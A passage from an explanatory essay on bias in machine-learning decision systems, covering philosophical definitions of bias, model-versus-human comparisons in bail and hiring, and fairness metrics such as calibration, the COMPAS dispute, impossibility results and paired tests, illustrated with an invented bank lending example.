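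However, the referee's mistakes always favour the defender. He is neutral between the teams but biased against attackers, so the example supports the idea that bias depends on the comparison one has in mind.

Kelly replies to such cases that he is offering what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called an *explication*, which replaces an untidy everyday concept with a more useful one and may depart from ordinary usage at the margins. The critic answers that the departure is not marginal. On Kelly's account, anyone who regularly makes the same logical mistake would also count as biased, such as someone who regularly infers that it rained from "if it rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet".

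Kelly's more promising response is that typical biases violate a *symmetry*, a requirement to treat like cases alike. Errors in long division usually favour nobody, which may be why they don't look like bias. If a bank employee's errors always increased what customers owed, people would suspect bias. But respecting a symmetry does not make conduct good. The critic cites a football player's remark that his coach, Vince Lombardi, treated all the players the same, "like dogs". A bank that refused every applicant would likewise treat A and B alike.

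### Can bias be neutral?

Kelly accepts that people sometimes use "bias" without criticism, as when they call a coin biased because it lands on heads too often. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, doubts that the word has this non-evaluative sense, and argues that distinguishing it from the evaluative sense fails to protect Kelly's account from counterexamples. Kelly replies in *In Defense of Bias* that not every non-evaluative use is a misuse.

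Johnson begins from the neutral sense. In her view, a bias is whatever leads from evidence that fits several conclusions to just one of them. When people look at certain shaded circles on a flat page, they see bumps and hollows, because human vision works as if light comes from above. That assumption is usually correct on land, but an animal in the deep sea, where light often comes from below, would need the opposite one. Johnson thinks social biases work similarly. She imagines three evaluators who reject a woman's application to study mathematics. One has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thought, one sincerely believes in equality but finds her somehow unsuitable, and one is a program trained on the careers of past students. They reach the same conclusion from the same input by different means, so Johnson says they have the same bias. A separate theory must explain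 why this bias is bad and the one about light is usually helpful.

If Berker is right, Mitchell chose a misleading word, but his argument still holds with a different one, since two rules still fit the lender's records. The dispute matters more when someone dismisses a complaint about a model by saying that all models are biased. Mitchell's argument does not justify the dismissal, because he proved only that learners need assumptions, and the complaint is about an objectionable bias. Johnson's neutral definition does not justify it either, since she accepts that some biases are harmful.

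### Asymmetries

Waters and Honenberger think Danks and London's definition is too broad. A crime deviates from a legal standard, and an athlete who fails a try-out deviates from a performance standard, but neither is a case of bias. Waters and Honenberger therefore adopt Kelly's idea of symmetry and define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". Like Danks and London's definition, this one is neutral, in that it doesn't treat every bias as a fault. For example, hospital records should be asymmetrical in showing more prostate cancer in men than in women.

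They argue that when a bias is unacceptable, it is almost always because it makes something less accurate, distributes resources unfairly, or departs from a valid ideal of reasoning or procedure. One bias can do several of these things. Suppose a food charity has a rule to rank requests by severity of need and then by distance from its stores, but it puts requests from certain places last however severe the need. The charity has broken its own procedure and may also have treated those places unfairly.

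The same distinctions apply to the bank's model. Its prediction for B is inaccurate and its refusals are unfair to B, but people disagree about whether its training departed from an ideal of reasoning. Correcting the records would fix the inaccuracy and the unfairness.

But the definition may be broader than Waters and Honenberger intend. They treat inaccuracy as an asymmetry between a representation and the thing it represents. Bathroom scales that add two kilograms to everyone's weight have the same error for all users, so they are biased only in this extended sense. If a mismatch between a reading and a weight is an asymmetry, a mismatch between a person's conduct and the law seems to be one too, and crimes would again count as biases. Waters and Honenberger could answer that the law is not a relevant symmetry standard, but they would then need to explain what makes a standard relevant.

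### Can the choice of assumptions be value-free?

If every learner needs assumptions, someone has to choose them. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson argues that nobody can choose them without relying on social or political values. She first rejects the idea that a model can consider "just the facts", since facts about past cases never determine what will happen in new ones. She also rejects a more plausible ideal that allows only assumptions that serve truth, such as a preference for simple theories that are consistent with accepted ones.

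Johnson argues that an apparently neutral preference can carry social values. In 1992 US regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien at the same dose for men and women, after trials in which researchers ignored average differences in metabolism between the sexes. Two decades later, other researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should. A single dose was simpler, but Johnson argues that it seemed reasonable only because the trial researchers took men's bodies as typical.

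She also argues that deciding how much error to accept requires a judgement about harm. A program that detects people can be allowed more mistakes if it switches on an office light than if it helps a car avoid pedestrians. The invented bank makes such a judgement when it weighs the cost of a default against the profit from a good loan.

The argument about harm is persuasive, but the Ambien case is weaker evidence that values and facts cannot be separated. Prescribing the same dose to men and women relied on the factual assumption that they process the drug at similar rates, and a trial comparing them could have refuted it. Social values may explain why nobody checked, but ordinary standards of accuracy were enough to identify the mistake.

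Sterkenburg agrees that values influence the design of learning algorithms, but he thinks Johnson reaches this conclusion too quickly. People often make an assumption because they believe it is true of the problem. For example, a chemist who believes that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form can use one sample of a salt to predict the form of the next. Johnson traces her argument to David Hume's problem of induction, which is that nothing seems to justify expecting the future to resemble the past. Sterkenburg replies that if Hume is right, social values cannot justify that expectation either. Developers combine beliefs about the problem with practical considerations. For example, LeCun's team trained its network on squared error rather than the number of misread digits, because the training method needs an error measure that changes smoothly.

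### Choosing a convenient standard

A worry about this whole view is that it makes "unbiased" too easy to achieve. Every model agrees perfectly with its own outputs, so every model is unbiased by at least one standard. The bank's model also passes a test that sounds more serious:

| Standard | Reference value | Prediction of 0.6 for B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the bank's records | 0.6 | unbiased |
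| Agreement with what borrowers did | 0.8 | 20 points too low |
| Equal predictions for groups that repay equally often | 0.8, the prediction for A | biased against B |

The bank could truthfully announce that an audit had found no bias relative to its records, and go on refusing everyone in B.

The bank cannot choose freely among these standards, because its use of the model determines which one is relevant. It uses the model to predict who will repay, so the standard of accuracy is whether borrowers repay. Similarly, in Danks and London's example, a self-driving car trained only in Pittsburgh may be unbiased relative to driving in Pittsburgh, but if its maker sells it throughout the United States, the relevant standard is driving nationwide. The maker could restrict its claim to Pittsburgh, but it would then have to restrict sales as well.

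Moral and legal standards also apply, whether or not the model's owner accepts them. The psychologist Joseph Cesario criticised experiments on bias, arguing that participants who act on stereotypes may not be making an error by Bayesian standards. Seppälä (2022) replies that researchers can still call such decisions biased, because they reflect illegal and morally condemnable discrimination. If she is right, a decision can be statistically sound and still be biased in a sense that matters.

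The standards that apply to people also depend partly on their roles. Public Discourse describes a woman who, during an emergency at a swimming pool, makes a rational and seemingly impartial choice at the expense of a child to whom she has a special obligation. Most people would think her callous. If she were a lifeguard with a duty to everyone in the pool, they would think the same choice tragic but not callous. For similar reasons, a man may favour his sister over a stranger when lending his own savings, but not when lending a bank's money as a loan officer.

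Some disputes remain because people disagree about the moral standard itself. Danks and London consider whether a self-driving car should minimise total casualties or give priority to its passengers. Whichever rule its designers choose, some people will think the car is biased. They add that if people would trust only cars that put passengers first, and such cars greatly reduced road deaths, there might be a moral obligation to build them. Someone who believes all lives count equally could accept this argument and still think the cars are biased.

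Reasonable standards can also conflict, as some measures of fairness do. Waters and Honenberger argue that nobody should have to do the impossible, so developers should choose the measure that best suits a system's use and be open about the trade-offs.

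## The view that the fair comparison is with human judgement

When an organisation decides whether to use a model, the alternative is usually a person. Some economists and computer scientists therefore judge a model against that person instead of against perfection.

The invented bank's model does badly in this comparison. Suppose a loan officer is prejudiced against group B but has some ability to tell good borrowers from bad ones. Of every 1,000 applicants from B, the officer lends to 320 of the 800 who would repay and 40 of the 200 who would default. The officer turns away 480 creditworthy applicants and earns the bank 320 × €300 − 40 × €700 = €68,000. The model turns away all 800 creditworthy applicants and earns nothing. Another model might easily beat this officer, so the comparison has to be made case by case.

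### Why a machine might be more rational than a person

Marwala argues that machines can never be fully rational but can be more rational than people. Both work with incomplete information, and in most practical problems neither can know whether it has found the best option. But people can't make sense of 10,000 variables by looking at them, because the human brain did not evolve for such tasks. Computers can process that many, and they get faster every year. In an earlier paper, *Semi-bounded Rationality* (2013), he also argues that human judgement is inconsistent, because it may depend on whether someone is hungry or angry.

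His later claim is also hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, where he insists that rationality has no degrees and is "either there or absent". That would mean nothing could be more rational than anything else. The later claim makes better sense if "more rational" means having looser limits on information and computation.

Looser limits and greater consistency do not guarantee fewer errors. Suppose a loan officer's estimates of B's repayment rate average 0.8, the true figure, with a day-to-day variance of 0.01, so their mean squared error is also 0.01. The bank's model always gives 0.6, so its squared error is 0.04. The model would be more accurate only if the officer's estimates had a variance above 0.04.

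### Finding and repairing bias

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), the economist Sendhil Mullainathan compared two studies he had worked on. One examined the health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness. In the other, from 2004, he and Marianne Bertrand tested employers for racial bias by sending them fictitious résumés. They collected job advertisements every day, faxed the résumés, set up phone numbers with voicemail and waited months for replies. To test the algorithm, by contrast, the researchers could examine its output for each of hundreds of thousands of patients.

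The two biases also differed in how hard they were to fix. The résumé study found bias on average but could not show that any one firm was at fault, and training people to overcome implicit bias seems to have a modest effect at best. The health researchers quickly built a prototype that would fix the algorithm, and so did its manufacturer. Mullainathan compares this to photography, where a camera that does not register dark skin is much easier to fix than a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people.

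Kleinberg, Ludwig and Mullainathan, writing with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, also argue that algorithms, with the right safeguards, make it far easier to know whether discrimination has occurred. They reason that people have to specify what they want from an algorithm in order to build it, which exposes trade-offs that a human decision-maker can leave vague.

At the bank, an auditor could enter "A" and "B" and immediately see the two predictions, but would still need the payment slips to know that one was wrong. Biased models can also be hard to repair. Amazon's engineers edited their recruiting models but still could not be sure that the models ignored an applicant's sex.

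An auditor also needs access. Mullainathan says his optimism depends on "proper regulation", which the United States did not have when he wrote. He wanted companies to store the data they use to build and test algorithms, and a well-funded agency with trained auditors to examine them. Without these, a company's model may go untested even if it is easy to test in principle.

### Bail decisions in New York

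*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that a model can outperform people at a serious decision. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail, largely by predicting what the defendant would do if released. The study used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Its model was trained to predict what the paper calls "crime", mainly failure to appear in court, from facts such as the current charge and criminal record, without using race.

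The records have selective labels, since they do not show what detained defendants would have done. To get around this, the researchers used the fact that the courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers can take the 90 whom the lenient judges released, have the model detain the ten it considers riskiest, and compare the remaining 80 with those whom the strict judges released. With invented numbers, the result might be:

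| | Lenient judges | Strict judges | Lenient judges, then the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants released, out of 100 | 90 | 80 | 80 |
| Released defendants who miss court | 18 | 15 | 10 |

The strict judges detain ten more people than the lenient ones and prevent three missed appearances. The model also detains ten more than the lenient judges but prevents eight. The researchers observe every outcome in this comparison, so they do not have to guess how anyone in jail would have behaved.

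However, this method can test only a model that detains more people than the lenient judges do. To estimate what would happen if a model made all the decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues had to infer the outcomes of detained defendants from those of released defendants with similar records. In this simulation, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime. If judges had noticed signs of danger that were not in the records, the detained defendants would be riskier than released defendants with similar records, and the simulation would overstate the gains.

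*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, notes that stricter judges did not concentrate their extra detentions on the riskiest defendants, and that a model trained to copy the judges' decisions reduced crime more than the judges did. The second finding supports Marwala's point about consistency, because such a model learns the judges' general policy and drops much of the variation from case to case. Besides being inconsistent, some judges appear to make systematic mistakes. In a later study of New York bail, described in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges do so when predicting misconduct.

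The projected gains assume that the model's recommendations replace every judge's decision, but courts usually give recommendations to judges, who may ignore them. Albright (2024) studied bail cases in Kentucky and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 50% in marginal cases, but that some judges followed the recommendations more than others. A court that used the New York model only to advise judges might therefore get only part of the projected benefit.

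### Racial disparities in the same city

Kleinberg and colleagues also found that a release policy based on the model could reduce racial disparities while keeping the gains, but this does not happen automatically. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2020), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull trained a similar model on New York cases from the same years, again without race. Their policy would release everyone below a single level of predicted risk, set to match the judges' release rate of 73%. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), they attributed two-thirds of the judges' own racial gap, or about five percentage points, to unequal treatment of defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

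| | Judges | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Release rate | 73% | 73% |
| Gap between white and Black release rates | 7.2 points | 10.4 points |
| Gap between defendants with equal potential for misconduct | about 5 points | 7.9 points |

By this measure, the model treated Black defendants worse than the judges did. Most of the gap came from defendants who would have missed court or been arrested again. The model would release an estimated 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. The gap was much smaller among defendants who would have done neither. These figures are compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' finding that someone could design a fairer policy around the predictions, because Arnold and colleagues tested a policy that simply followed the predictions.

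To estimate how often detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, Arnold and colleagues compared 268 judges with different release rates. They worked out how misconduct changed as judges released more people, and extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. They then measured the model's bias again using only released defendants, as a less careful auditor might, and got a figure just 1.2 points lower.

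This partly answers the objection that human decisions selected the outcomes the comparison depends on. In New York, the selection distorted the estimate of racial bias only a little. But the method needs many decision-makers, roughly random assignment and some decision-makers who release nearly everyone. The invented bank lends to nobody in B, so there is no trend to extend. The method also does not correct the outcomes themselves. Arnold and colleagues count a new arrest as misconduct, so Mayson's objection to arrest data applies to their figures too, although a missed court date depends less on the police.

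### Federal judges and a language model

Researchers have recently made similar comparisons with language models. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. A general had been convicted of aiding war crimes in the former Yugoslavia, and the question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes. In two of the experiment's four versions, the defendant was a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation. In the other two, he was a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. For each defendant, one version supplied a precedent for upholding the conviction and the other a precedent for overturning it.

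The defendant's attitude was legally irrelevant, but the judges were more likely to rule for a sympathetic defendant and gave the precedent little weight. GPT-4o followed the precedent and disregarded sympathy. Posner and Saran got similar results with numerous other models. In another of Posner's experiments, on which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute, human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

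The war crimes experiment was small, with about eight judges for each version, and its two defendants differed in nationality as well as remorse. Few people would defend the judges if they were reacting to nationality, but if they were reacting to remorse, whether they were wrong depends on what judges are supposed to do. Law students, like the model, had followed the precedent and ignored sympathy, and Posner and Saran point out that most people would not think students qualified to be judges. They leave open whether the model was a better or worse judge than the humans.

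Models do not beat people at every kind of evaluation. IZA's *AI as the evaluator* (2026) summarises research by Rilke and Sliwka on performance reviews, in which language models were as prone as people to being too generous in subjective reviews. When the models had objective data, they did much better than people.

### The same error everywhere

Comparing one model with one person can miss the harm that a widely used model does. Suppose each of ten lenders wrongly refuses 20% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are independent, all ten will refuse only about one creditworthy applicant in ten million. If all ten use the same model, the average error rate is still 20%, but they all refuse the same people, so a fifth of creditworthy applicants cannot borrow from any of them.

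*Monocultural Biases* (2026) raises this concern about hiring. A recent survey found that 62% of UK companies use AI in hiring. A field experiment at 108 large US firms found that employers called back white applicants 1.6 percentage points more often on average, as *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) notes, but discrimination varied greatly between firms, so an applicant whom one firm treated unfairly could try another. Language models from different companies have similar training data and post-training, so they may all reject the same people. *Monocultural Biases* compares models from ten providers and reports, for example, that post-training made models 3.6% less likely to hire older workers.

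The ten-lender example exaggerates the difference, because people share prejudices and models do not always agree. In a Hebrew University study, different models often judged the same person differently, according to Dataconomy. But Yaniv Dover, one of the researchers, said that the models' biases could be more systematic than people's and sometimes stronger.

Variation between people also has drawbacks. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes research in which judges decide similar bail cases very differently, so a defendant's freedom depends partly on which judge is on duty. A job applicant can benefit from variation by applying elsewhere, but a defendant cannot choose a different judge. The objection is therefore much stronger for hiring and lending than for bail.

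Defenders of models can also reply that a shared error is easier to find and that one repair corrects it everywhere. According to Mullainathan, the health-care algorithm affected roughly a hundred million people. Correcting it could therefore help many patients, but the error had already affected them before anyone measured it.

Leaving the final decision to people may not preserve the variety in their errors either. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that people who choose job candidates with a biased model's advice tend to adopt its preferences. If managers at many firms used the same model, their errors could become similar even though each manager could still disagree with it.

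### Less biased than a person

Some critics object that a model can be less biased than a person and still be biased. This is true, and people who favour the human comparison can accept it, because they are asking which decision-maker to use. Rejecting a model for being imperfect leaves the decision with someone who may be worse. *Keeping Algorithms Fair*, in *Communications of the ACM*, quotes Mullainathan as saying that whenever an algorithm turns out to be biased, we should worry even more about human decision-making.

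That inference is too quick when the fault lies in a model's design. The health-care algorithm was designed to predict cost, but only a test of doctors could show whether they would have made the same mistake when choosing patients for the same programme.

The result also depends on which people the researchers test and under what conditions. *Man and machine* notes that people predict reoffending considerably less accurately when they are not told immediately whether each guess was right. Real judges rarely get such feedback, and they have to deal with police reports and victims' statements as well as a tidy list of facts. A model could therefore be less accurate than people in a laboratory but more accurate than judges in court, or the reverse if the extra material contains something useful.

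The order of questions about humans and AI can affect people's opinions of both. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* describes a study of discrimination in public-sector hiring. Participants viewed AI more favourably if they had first thought about the limitations of human decision-makers, while those who considered AI first became more critical of the humans.

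A more serious problem is that comparing only the current model with the current staff may leave out the best option. The bank would do better to keep its prejudiced loan officer than to use the model. But if it checked the payment slips and corrected the model's prediction for B, it would earn €100,000 instead of the officer's €68,000 and turn away no creditworthy applicants.

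## How bias in a learned system is measured

To measure a model's bias, an auditor has to compare its output with something, usually what actually happened, the model's answer to a nearly identical case, or the model's other answers. The bank's model passes some of these tests and fails others.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

A model is *calibrated* if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Among applicants to whom a bank's model gives a 0.6 chance of repaying a loan, 60% should repay, and auditors usually check this separately for each group. Auditors can also calculate what share of the people who repaid would have been refused a loan, and what share of those who defaulted would have been approved. Each of these *error rates* should be about the same in every group. *Statistical parity* ignores outcomes and requires the bank to approve the same share of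 each group.

| Test of the bank's model | Using the records | Using what borrowers did |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration in A | predicts 80%, 80% repaid | predicts 80%, 80% repaid |
| Calibration in B | predicts 60%, 60% repaid | predicts 60%, 80% repaid |
| Repayers refused | 0% of A, 100% of B | 0% of A, 100% of B |
| Defaulters approved | 100% of A, 0% of B | 100% of A, 0% of B |
| Approval rate | 100% of A, 0% of B | 100% of A, 0% of B |

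An auditor who relied on the records would find the model perfectly calibrated. The error rates differ between the groups whichever data the auditor uses. But they would differ just as much if B's records were correct, so the auditor can't use them to detect the clerks' mistakes either.

Calibration is a weak requirement even when the data are accurate. Suppose again that B's true repayment rate is 60% because half of its members have insecure jobs. A prediction of 0.6 for everyone in B is calibrated, although the bank could have identified the half with secure jobs, 80% of whom repay. A lender that wanted to refuse everyone in B could ignore job security on purpose and still make calibrated predictions.

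### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over these tests concerns COMPAS, a Northpointe tool that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of people in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them the police arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

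| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk label, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those with a higher-risk label | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label was right about equally often for both groups (last row), a property called *predictive parity*. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were calibrated. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the same data and confirmed the facts behind all three claims. The scores were roughly calibrated and had predictive parity at any reasonably high cut-off, and the error rates differed across the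 whole range of cut-offs.

ProPublica and Northpointe were answering different questions. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how often people with that score reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely they are to get a high score anyway. ProPublica made much the same point in its response to Northpointe, whose customers are mainly judges.

Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. Among people the police did not arrest again, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

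ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling its data. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the mistake raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%, so the table's rearrest rates are probably too high. It also affected how often a higher-risk label appeared to be right. It had little effect on the two error rates, because each compares only people with the same outcome, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

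### Why the measures conflict

Predictive parity and equal error rates generally cannot both hold when the groups have different *base rates*, meaning the outcome is more common in one group than in the other. Suppose a tool labels people as high risk in two groups of 1,000. In both groups, it labels 80% of the people who will reoffend (its *sensitivity*), and 80% of the people it labels do reoffend (its *precision*).

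| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The *false-positive rate* is the share of people who do not reoffend but get the label anyway. It is four times as high in the first group, although the tool is equally sensitive and equally precise in both. Chouldechova gives the general relationship:

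$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, PPV is the precision, and FNR is the false-negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 in the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 in the second. If two groups have the same precision and the same false-negative rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates have to differ.

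The tool's designers could equalise the false-positive rates, but then either sensitivity or precision would differ between the groups. To bring the first group's rate down to 5% at the same precision, the tool could label only 125 people, 100 of them correctly, and it would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders. For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculates that matching the white false-positive rate in this way would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. Alternatively, the designers could set sensitivity at 80% and the false-positive rate at 20% in both groups. In the second group, the tool would then label 160 people correctly and 160 wrongly, so its precision would fall to 50%. Chouldechova thinks that letting precision differ may be the best choice in some cases, partly because even a small difference in precision allows much more freedom over the error rates.

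*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores rather than yes-or-no labels. It considers three conditions: the scores are calibrated in each group, people who will reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and people who will not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

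The reason is fairly simple. If a group's scores are calibrated, their average equals the group's base rate $p$. Let $y$ be the average score of those who reoffend and $x$ the average of those who do not. Then $py + (1-p)x = p$, which rearranges to

$$x = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-y)$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups but $p$ differs, the equation can hold in both only when $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, which is perfect prediction. This argument does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to a human who assigns them.

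The theorem does not justify the invented bank's unfairness to B, because the two groups actually repay at the same rate. A prediction of 0.8 for everyone would satisfy all three conditions. But an auditor who trusted the records would see base rates of 80% and 60%, and might conclude that some unfairness to B was mathematically unavoidable. The base rates for COMPAS are also open to doubt, since they are rates of arrest rather than crime, and Chouldechova warns that this could make the tests misleading.

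Later work has refined these results. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) studies how the sizes of violations of fairness criteria constrain one another, since a large gap in error rates is usually worse than a small one. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), predictive parity and equal error rates can both hold when people change their behaviour in response to the rule, so base rates are not fixed in advance. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair, though approximate fairness remains possible.

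### Changing one feature of a case

Auditors often have no outcomes to compare the model's outputs with, for example when they test a chatbot on fictitious job applications. They can instead use a *paired test*, which changes one irrelevant feature of a case and checks whether the output changes. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the two applicants in each pair had the same education and work history and differed only in name. The usual measure is the approval rate for one version minus the rate for the other, in percentage points.

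Suppose the bank tests two chatbots on 1,000 pairs of loan applications that are identical except for the applicant's group:

| | First chatbot | Second chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Approves both applicants | 600 | 440 |
| Approves only the applicant from A | 50 | 210 |
| Approves only the applicant from B | 30 | 190 |
| Refuses both applicants | 320 | 160 |
| Approval rate for A | 65% | 65% |
| Approval rate for B | 63% | 63% |

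Both chatbots have a gap of 2 percentage points in favour of A. *McNemar's test* estimates whether chance could easily have produced such a gap. It uses only the pairs with different decisions, because if the group made no difference, each of these pairs would be as likely to favour B as A. If $b$ pairs favour A and $c$ pairs favour B, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

This is 19² ÷ 80 ≈ 4.5 for the first chatbot and 19² ÷ 400 ≈ 0.9 for the second. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so by the usual convention only the first gap is statistically significant.

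The second chatbot may still be the worse one. It made different decisions in 400 of the 1,000 pairs, and if the applicants' group caused those differences, it treated many people arbitrarily, sometimes favoring one group and sometimes the other. The differences could also come from randomness in how the chatbot picks its answers. An auditor can check for this by submitting exactly the same application twice and seeing whether the decisions differ. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* reduced this problem by setting the temperature to zero.

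Statistical significance also depends on the number of pairs. With 24,024 pairs in that study, a split of 953 to 443 in favour of white names was highly significant, but the gap was only 2.12 percentage points. The researchers used each job advertisement for four pairs, and decisions about the same job may be alike, so they calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole advertisements instead of single pairs. They also tested 14 models for racial bias. Even if none were biased, 14 independent tests would have a 51% chance of producing at least one "significant" gap. When the researchers applied a stricter threshold to allow for this, two of the gaps were no longer significant.

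The bank's original model approves everyone in A and refuses identical applicants from B, so its gap in a paired test is 100 points, the largest possible. The version that uses the applicant's district instead of the group letter would pass the test, because changing the letter doesn't change the model's input. But it still refuses most applicants from B. To find the problem, the auditor would have to change the district as well, and would first have to decide whether the district is an irrelevant feature.

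### Measuring a cognitive bias

Tests for cognitive bias apply the same idea to answers on a scale. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, gave language models two versions of a management decision. The treatment version contained something that should not affect the answer, such as an irrelevant number or a different wording, and the control version did not. Each model chose among numbered options, ten times for each version. The bias score is

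$$s = k \times \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1}$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the average answers in the treatment and control versions, and $n$ is the number of options, which makes $n-1$ the length of the scale. The value of $k$ is either 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction that people tend to show.

Suppose a chatbot estimates an applicant's chance of repaying on a scale with 11 options. Its average answer is option 7, but rises to option 9 when the file mentions that the previous applicant had a 95% chance. The score for anchoring is (9 − 7) ÷ 10 = 0.2. If the previous applicant's chance was 5% and the average answer fell to option 5, $k$ would be −1 and the score would be −1 × (5 − 7) ÷ 10 = 0.2.

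Averaging such scores can hide a bias, because 0.2 in one case and −0.2 in another add up to zero even though neither answer should have moved. Kraishan therefore also reports the size of each shift regardless of direction, which matters because many shifts in the study went against the human pattern. But random variation alone makes the average size greater than zero. If a chatbot's answers have a standard deviation of two options on the 11-point scale, and the auditor collects ten for each version, the shifts will have an average size of about 0.07 even if the chatbot is unbiased.

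The feature that the auditor adds must also be truly irrelevant. Tversky and Kahneman's subjects could see that a wheel of fortune had produced the number. But the previous applicant's 95% chance may be weak evidence about the sort of people who apply to this bank, so a chatbot that moved its estimate slightly towards that figure might be reasoning well.

The bank's model rejects everyone in group B, but it has no anchoring bias and would score zero on a test for it, because its only input is the applicant's group.

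### Checking answers against each other

An auditor can also look for answers that cannot all be right. Suppose a chatbot gives an applicant a 60% chance of repaying a loan and, in another conversation, a 50% chance of defaulting. The auditor can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing whether the applicant will repay. If the chatbot used these numbers to bet, it would pay €60 for a ticket worth €100 if the applicant repays and €50 for one worth €100 if the applicant defaults. It would spend €110 and receive €100 in either case. A similar test checks that a chatbot does not rate an applicant as more likely to repay *and* own a house than to repay. People often make this mistake, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

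Preferences can be inconsistent too. Someone who prefers loan X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X might pay a small fee for each exchange and end up with the original loan and less money. A simpler test of consistency is to present the same two options in a different order. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the order affected 30%, 56% and 66% of the choices made by three language models from 2024.

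Only some of *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the best-known benchmark with "rationality" in its name, tests consistency. It includes tests for the conjunction fallacy and for the effect of wording on choices. But it covers six fields, including psychology, economics and game theory, and much of it consists of questionnaires written for people, reasoning problems, and games that a model plays against copies of itself.

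No consistency test would find the error in the bank's model, because its probabilities for applicants from B, 0.6 for repaying and 0.4 for defaulting, add up to 1 and never change.

### When a test measures something else

A benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. The one by Zhou and colleagues includes several questionnaires in which people describe themselves, such as the Need for Cognition scale, which is about how much someone enjoys thinking. A person's answers are some evidence of how they think, but a chatbot's answers may only show how it has learned to describe itself. The benchmark also measures attitudes to risk, although someone who dislikes risk can be rational by the standard theory of choice.

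*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, examined four benchmarks that compare pairs of sentences to detect stereotypes in language systems. It found that the benchmarks often lacked a clear explanation of what they were measuring. If one sentence contains a stereotype and the other differs from it in several ways, a model may prefer one of them for reasons unrelated to the stereotype.

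*CogBias* has similar problems. Huang and colleagues define a cognitive bias as a departure from a correct answer, but for judgements such as estimates, they count an answer as accurate if it matches the model's own answer in the control version. Suppose a chatbot estimates a loan applicant's chance of repaying at 60%, then sees an irrelevant number and changes its estimate to 80%, which is correct. The benchmark would count the correct estimate as biased. This is a reasonable way to detect the number's influence, but it does not measure accuracy.

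Their score for whether a model favours the first option in a list is

$$1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|$$

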